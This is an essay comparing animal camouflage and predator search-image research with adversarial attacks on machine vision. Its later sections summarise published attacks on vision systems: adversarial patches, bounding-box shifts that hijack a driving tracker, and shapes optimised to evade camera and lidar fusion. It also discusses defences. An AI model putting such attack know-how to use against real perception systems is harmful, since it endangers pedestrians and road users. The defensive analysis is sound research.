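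If the trend is real, bold markings should suit rare prey and prey whose predators hunt many species. They would be a greater disadvantage when a long-lived specialist predator meets the same species repeatedly.

A predator that forms a search image gets better at finding the prey it has met recently and worse at finding other prey. The people in these experiments kept getting better at finding every type, so the researchers doubt that these people had formed search images.

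Troscianko, Skelhorn and Stevens (2018) tested this more directly in *Camouflage strategies interfere differently with observer search images*. Each of 360 people searched 64 screens, each with one target. The targets used background matching, disruptive camouflage or "distractive" camouflage, which had a conspicuous spot inside the outline. The first 32 screens mixed two of these types. For most people, the next 16 showed a single type, to encourage a search image, while a control group continued with the mixture. The last 16 showed one type to everybody, and for some people this was a switch.

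People generally found targets faster in the second phase than in the first, but when the second phase contained only disruptive targets, their times stayed about the same or got longer. The researchers conclude that disruptive patterns can stop observers from improving with experience.

A change in the mix of targets could explain part of this result more simply. The first phase mixed disruptive targets with an easier type, so average times could rise in an all-disruptive phase even if people were still improving. The statistical model had no separate term for target type.

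The evidence that switching between target types hurts performance is also weak. Only one of 12 comparisons was statistically significant, with people who switched from distractive to disruptive targets taking longer than people who had searched only for disruptive ones. If the tests were independent and there was no effect, the chance of at least one such result in 12 would be 46 per cent. The people who switched also did no worse than the control group, which had seen a mixture of targets and should have had no search image to give up.

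The two studies' findings about disruptive targets can both be correct. The 2013 experiments measured learning from the first screen, while the 2018 study gave everybody 32 practice screens first, because pilot tests had shown little improvement after about 30. High contrast might help people learn early on without helping them later.

### Blue jays and the advantage of being rare

The evidence for search images is stronger in birds. Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, had four captive blue jays hunt digital moths on a screen with a grainy grey background. Half the displays contained a moth. The jays received a food pellet for pecking a moth and pecked a green circle to move on if they found nothing. Detected moths were much less likely to breed. The researchers kept the population at 200 moths for 100 generations and ran the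 experiment three times from the same starting population.

On the researchers' scales, the moths' average concealment rose by 29 per cent and their diversity by 95 per cent. To find out whether the jays had caused the rise in diversity, Bond and Kamil compared these moths with two sets of control populations. In one set, moths bred at random. In the other, a formula selected for concealment as strongly as the jays had, but regardless of how common each pattern was. All three populations hunted by jays ended up more diverse than those under the formula, and two of the three were more diverse than those that bred at random.

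The moths hunted by jays were also less well hidden than those under the formula. A moth with an unusual pattern could survive with a mediocre match to the background, because the jays were looking for other patterns.

The order in which the jays found moths supports this explanation. The more one of the best-hidden moths differed from the last moth a jay had found, the less likely the jay was to detect it. This difference had no clear effect for moths that were easier to see, as expected if a bird needs a search image only for prey it would otherwise miss.

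A simple calculation, which is not a published result, shows how search images protect rare forms. Suppose a moth species has two equally well-hidden forms. A jay detects a moth 80 per cent of the time if it has the same form as the last one the jay found, and 60 per cent of the time if it has the other form. In the long run, the chance that the last moth found had a given form equals that form's share of the population, *s*. The jay therefore detects moths of that form with probability

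0.8*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*) = 0.6 + 0.2*s*

A rare form that makes up 10 per cent of the population is detected 62 per cent of the time, while the common form is detected 78 per cent of the time. If the survivors breed equally well, the rare form's share rises from 10 to 16 per cent in one generation. Its advantage shrinks as it spreads and disappears when the two forms are equally common, so both persist.

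A form's survival depends on how well it is hidden as well as how rare it is. In an earlier experiment with the jays, a new form was so well hidden that the birds seldom found it even after it became common, and it drove all the other forms to extinction.

The background also affected how varied the moths became. When jays hunted on complex backgrounds full of moth-like details, they searched slowly and relied heavily on selective attention, and a broad range of moths evolved. On backgrounds with large, uniform patches, the jays could scan a whole patch quickly, so rare forms had less of an advantage and the moths varied less.

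### Training a model on attacks

An attacker may also benefit from using a pattern that the defender has not met. The usual way to prepare a model is adversarial training, which looks for model weights θ that solve

minimise E[max over δ of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*)]

The inner step finds the allowed change δ that most increases the current model's error. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct label despite that change. Training repeats the two steps many times, so the attacks keep adapting to the model. The formula offers no guarantee against changes outside the allowed set.

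Protection can be narrow even within one kind of attack, as Awad's group showed by doubling the perturbation budget against their robust ResNet-50. It can carry over even less to other kinds of attack. In 2020, Tong Wu, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik found that training against faint changes to every pixel gave classifiers very limited protection from physical attacks such as printed spectacle frames and stickers on stop signs. Training on small adversarial rectangles worked much better, although the real attacks had other shapes. Training can therefore protect against new patterns if the training attacks resemble them in the right way, which here probably meant making a large change confined to a small area.

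Recent work tries to train models on a wider range of adversarial patches. *IPG* (2025) describes an efficient way to generate patches for adversarial training and reports that training on them made models more robust. Showing that this protection is general also requires testing the models on patches from generators that were not used in training.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) makes that distinction in testing a related defence, which detects patched images before they reach the classifier. An image network such as VGG or a vision transformer turns each picture into features, and a traditional classifier uses these to separate clean pictures from patched ones. The "seen" condition uses the same patch in training and test, on different photographs, while the "unseen" condition tests on new patches, as if an attacker had arrived with a new design. The study also combines patches with image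 noise, because a detector that learns to recognise a clean copy of a patch could miss a degraded one.

Like a search image, adversarial training improves performance on familiar features but can leave unfamiliar ones undetected. However, a jay's search image is a temporary shift of attention, whereas a trained model keeps its weights until someone retrains it. A model can also train on thousands of patches in random order, which prevents birds from forming search images.

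A closer parallel would be a model that got worse at resisting one attack because it had trained on another. In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh found a similar effect in models trained against several kinds of change, which resisted each kind less well than models trained against that kind alone. Two attacks can require a model to rely on different features, however much attention it has, so the cause may not be limited attention, even though the effect looks similar.

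The design of the 2018 search-image study would suit this question. One model would train on patch type A, another on type B and a third on a mixture, each with the same number of examples. Comparing all three with an untrained model on both patch types would show whether training on one type merely fails to help with the other or makes performance on it worse.

### Changing the view, the prey or the sense

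Galloway, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Finding a signal hidden among noise*, review ways in which a predator can change the conditions that camouflage depends on, whereas learning changes only the observer. They stress that researchers have inferred much of this from experiments on when camouflage works, because few have tested the predators' methods directly.

A bird can search for prey from above, below or the side, and a fish can circle a likely hiding place. Moving can put a different background behind the prey or bring its shadow into view, although it does not restore the shading on a countershaded body. Movement also produces parallax, in which nearby objects shift across the view faster than distant ones. This can make an animal stand out from a background with exactly the same colours.

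Two eyes provide a similar cue without movement. Galloway and colleagues report that disruptive markings with enhanced edges, which create a false impression of depth, are less effective against binocular vision because it reveals the object's true shape. The benefit of binocular vision is smaller when the object moves.

Predators can also choose when and where to hunt. Hunting in some weather may expose prey whose countershading suits different lighting, and hunting against plainer backgrounds leaves fewer details to mistake for prey.

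Some predators make their prey move. The painted redstart, a small American bird, pivots with its wings and tail spread to show high-contrast patches, and insects that flee from the display become easy to see. In one set of tests, camouflaged prey were the least likely to flee, but 81 per cent of them still did, compared with 90 per cent of prey with warning colours and 95 per cent of prey with structural defences.

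An animal can move without being noticed. Some stick insects sway in the wind much as leaves do, and flickering light under trees or in shallow water makes moving targets harder to pick out.

Finally, a predator can use a sense that the pattern does not affect. Sharks and rays detect weak electric fields, so they can find flatfish that look like the seabed. Cuttlefish see polarised light, which may help them spot silvery fish. Some bats seem to tell a moth from the surface it rests on by differences in echo texture. It is often unclear whether these senses evolved to defeat camouflage or already served another purpose. Prey can also hide from more than one sense, and some moths have acoustic camouflage against bats.

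A machine can likewise use a moving camera, software that responds to motion, and a second sensor such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Parallax or lidar could show that a picture of a pedestrian on a wall is flat, but neither would necessarily correct a detector that misses a real pedestrian in a patterned shirt. To correct that error, the system would have to treat a solid object as important even when the camera's detector has no label for it.

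### Patterns for a target that is moving

A moving target's pattern may still make it harder to catch. Experiments on motion dazzle give mixed results, and the comparison with a plain target matters a lot.

*Motion dazzle and camouflage as distinct anti-predator defenses* describes two experiments in which people tried to catch moving targets. In one, they caught striped targets less often than targets with camouflage patterns. In the other, which had a more complex background, they caught both equally often but made more failed attempts at the striped ones. Plain grey targets did at least as well as striped ones in both experiments, and low-contrast patterns did better than high-contrast ones.

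In later experiments, stripes also had no unique advantage. Hughes, Troscianko and Stevens (2014), in *Motion dazzle and the effects of target patterning on capture success*, report that striped targets were among the hardest to catch, but so were several other designs. In *The role of stripe orientation in target capture success*, single targets with stripes parallel to their movement were easier to catch than those with perpendicular or slanting stripes. This difference disappeared when several targets moved at once, although dazzle in groups is a popular explanation for zebra stripes.

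In the largest experiment, the patterns evolved. For *The evolution of patterning during movement in a large-scale citizen science game* (2021), Hughes, Griffiths and colleagues installed a touchscreen game at the Eden Project, a visitor attraction in England. About 75,000 people caught more than 1.5 million "bugs", each moving at one of three speeds. Each generation had 128 bugs per speed. After each bug had been played five times, the software kept the 64 that had taken longest to catch and replaced the rest with copies, some of them mutated.

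In all four runs and at all three speeds, the bugs lost their markings and became a plain grey close to the background's average, rather than evolving stripes. Fast bugs gained about 170 milliseconds of survival time in the first ten generations, compared with 30 milliseconds in a simulation with random capture times.

A computer model of motion detection helps explain the result. Some bold stripes produced false signals about direction, and bugs with stronger ones tended to be harder to catch. But weak motion signals of any kind also helped, and plain grey bugs produced the weakest. The researchers suggest that stripes work only at certain angles to the direction of travel, while a faint target is hard to follow in any direction. The bugs turned at random every half second, so selection favoured a pattern that worked on average over many directions, much as expectation over transformation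 does. An animal that runs in a straight line might do better with stripes.

Dazzle paint also appears to mislead observers about a ship's heading less than early results suggested. In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had observers judge the headings of painted model ships through a periscope, and reported errors of up to about 60 degrees. Meese and Strong reanalysed his data and ran a new control experiment in *Blodgett's (1919) "Ship camouflage" 105 years on* (2025). They attribute only about 7 degrees of error to the painted patterns. They attribute a larger error, of 19 to 23 degrees, to observers' tendency to see any ship as heading more nearly along the horizon, whatever its paint.

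The two errors add up for some headings and cancel for others. *Dazzle camouflage*, a modern experiment on the same question, found that the second error usually cancelled the benefit of the first. People with sailing experience were less likely to see ships as heading along the horizon, so the painted patterns misled them more.

Evidence from animals remains scarce. In *Dazzling damselfish* (2024), Tosetto, Hart and Ryan filmed a black-and-white reef fish against striped backgrounds and calculated the motion signals that a predator's eye would receive. The calculations suggest confusing signals at the fish's edges and within its stripes, but they do not show that predators miss the fish more often. Comparative studies have linked stripes with speed and mobility in snakes and lizards. However, in a 2018 experiment with live frogs and toads as predators, dazzle patterns protected moving prey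 no better than plain colouring did.

### Combining frames, viewpoints and sensors

An attack on a machine's tracking software can produce the error that dazzle was supposed to produce. A tracker links detections from frame to frame, estimates each object's speed and keeps the object on its list through short gaps. Suppose it drops an object only after 60 missed frames in a row, which is two seconds of video at 30 frames per second. If a patch has a 90 per cent chance of hiding a pedestrian in each frame, independent of the other frames, the chance that it hides the pedestrian in any given run of 60 frames is only 0.2 per cent. Real misses cluster in particular views, so the true figure could be much higher, for the same reason that correlated noise limits the value of repeated looks.

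An attacker who expects a system to track objects can target its estimate of their speed. In 2020, Yunhan Jia and colleagues replaced the correct bounding box in a few frames of recorded driving video with one shifted in a chosen direction. The tracker then calculated a false speed and followed an empty part of the road. Its memory, which normally helps it through brief detection failures, prolonged the error. Attacks on an average of three frames succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time, while attacks that only targeted detection succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time.

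Extra cameras help most when they see the same object from different sides. Lyu's group used a single texture to fool models that rely on six cameras facing outwards from one car. Such cameras give wide coverage but seldom several views of the same vehicle. Cameras on opposite sides of a junction would be a harder test for a fixed pattern.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the system combines the two. The table shows an invented example in which a camera normally misses 5 per cent of objects and lidar misses 10 per cent. Each raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of empty scenes, and an attack makes the camera miss 90 per cent of objects. The calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent.

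| Rule for reporting an object | Missed normally | Missed under attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects it | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
| Both sensors detect it | 14.5% | 91% | 0.04% |

An attacker who wants to hide an object has to defeat both sensors if either can report an object on its own, but only the camera if both must agree. Requiring agreement makes it harder to create a false object, so the better rule depends on whether missing a real object or detecting a false one is more dangerous. Most modern systems merge the sensors' data inside a neural network, which may rely mainly on one sensor.

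The sensors' errors also stop being independent when an attacker designs for both. Shape affects both lidar and cameras, although colour barely affects lidar's measurement of distance. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues optimised the shapes of solid objects such as traffic cones so that systems combining the two sensors would miss them, and reported success rates above 90 per cent. Researchers have also designed shapes that hide people from infrared detectors, so switching to an infrared camera does not remove the problem.

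Random changes to the input give limited protection, since expectation over transformation can average over them.

### Predators and prey that evolve together

These defences prompt new attacks, which prompt new defences. *Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) simulated this kind of contest with 400 prey textures and 40 predators, each predator a small neural network. The predators started with a general ability to find conspicuous discs.

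At each step, the software places three disc-shaped prey on part of a photograph of, for example, leaf litter or gravel. Three predators each guess where the most conspicuous prey is. If the best guess lands on a disc, that prey dies, and a new one replaces it with a texture that combines those of the other two, with small mutations. The least accurate predator may starve if it has succeeded in fewer than 40 per cent of its last 20 hunts, and a slightly altered copy of a surviving predator takes its place. Each predator also keeps training on up to 500 pictures from its own hunts.

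A typical run lasts 12,000 steps and takes about three and a half hours on a laptop. Textures clashed with the background at first but came to blend into it, sometimes well enough to fool a person briefly. Backgrounds with a similar texture throughout nearly always produced good camouflage. Perhaps a third to a half of runs succeeded on backgrounds with large areas of different colours, which is consistent with how hard it is to find one compromise for very different backgrounds. Two runs that differed only in their random starting values reached similar scores with patterns that looked quite different.

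Reynolds scored each texture by how often it escaped the original predator in ten trials. That predator did not learn during the run. In two runs on redwood leaf litter, the average score rose quickly for about 5,000 steps, then more slowly. The textures therefore became harder for one fixed network to find. We can't tell whether the predators active in the simulation became better hunters, because the simulation did not track their skill on a fixed set of pictures. Reynolds proposes adding such a test.

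Without a direct check, steady progress is hard to distinguish from going round in circles. Predators might learn to find spots, lose that skill once the prey had switched to stripes, and then fail when spots returned. Bond and Kamil's jays showed signs of such a cycle, with their accuracy rising and falling about every ten generations. Researchers could save predators and prey from several stages of a run and test every combination to see whether later predators beat all the earlier prey, which would show lasting progress. Predators that fail against prey from long ago have only kept up with the latest patterns. Developers could run the same test with old and new attacks on old and new versions of a model.

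The simulation leaves out much that matters for physical attacks. Its prey are flat discs of a fixed size, always seen from the same distance under constant light. Reynolds picked most of the published examples by hand, though a later version can select them automatically. The prey also improve by selection alone, whereas an attacker with a surrogate model can use gradients.

Reynolds's predators and prey also learn from each other more evenly than attackers and defenders do. In nature, failure kills the prey but only deprives the predator of a meal, which should put more evolutionary pressure on the prey. An attacker who tests patterns privately on a surrogate model loses almost nothing when one fails, and the defender may not see a successful pattern until somebody uses it. Reynolds's predators, however, face each new texture as soon as it enters the population. A closer model of attacks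 would let the prey evolve for thousands of steps against an old copy of a predator before any current predator saw them.
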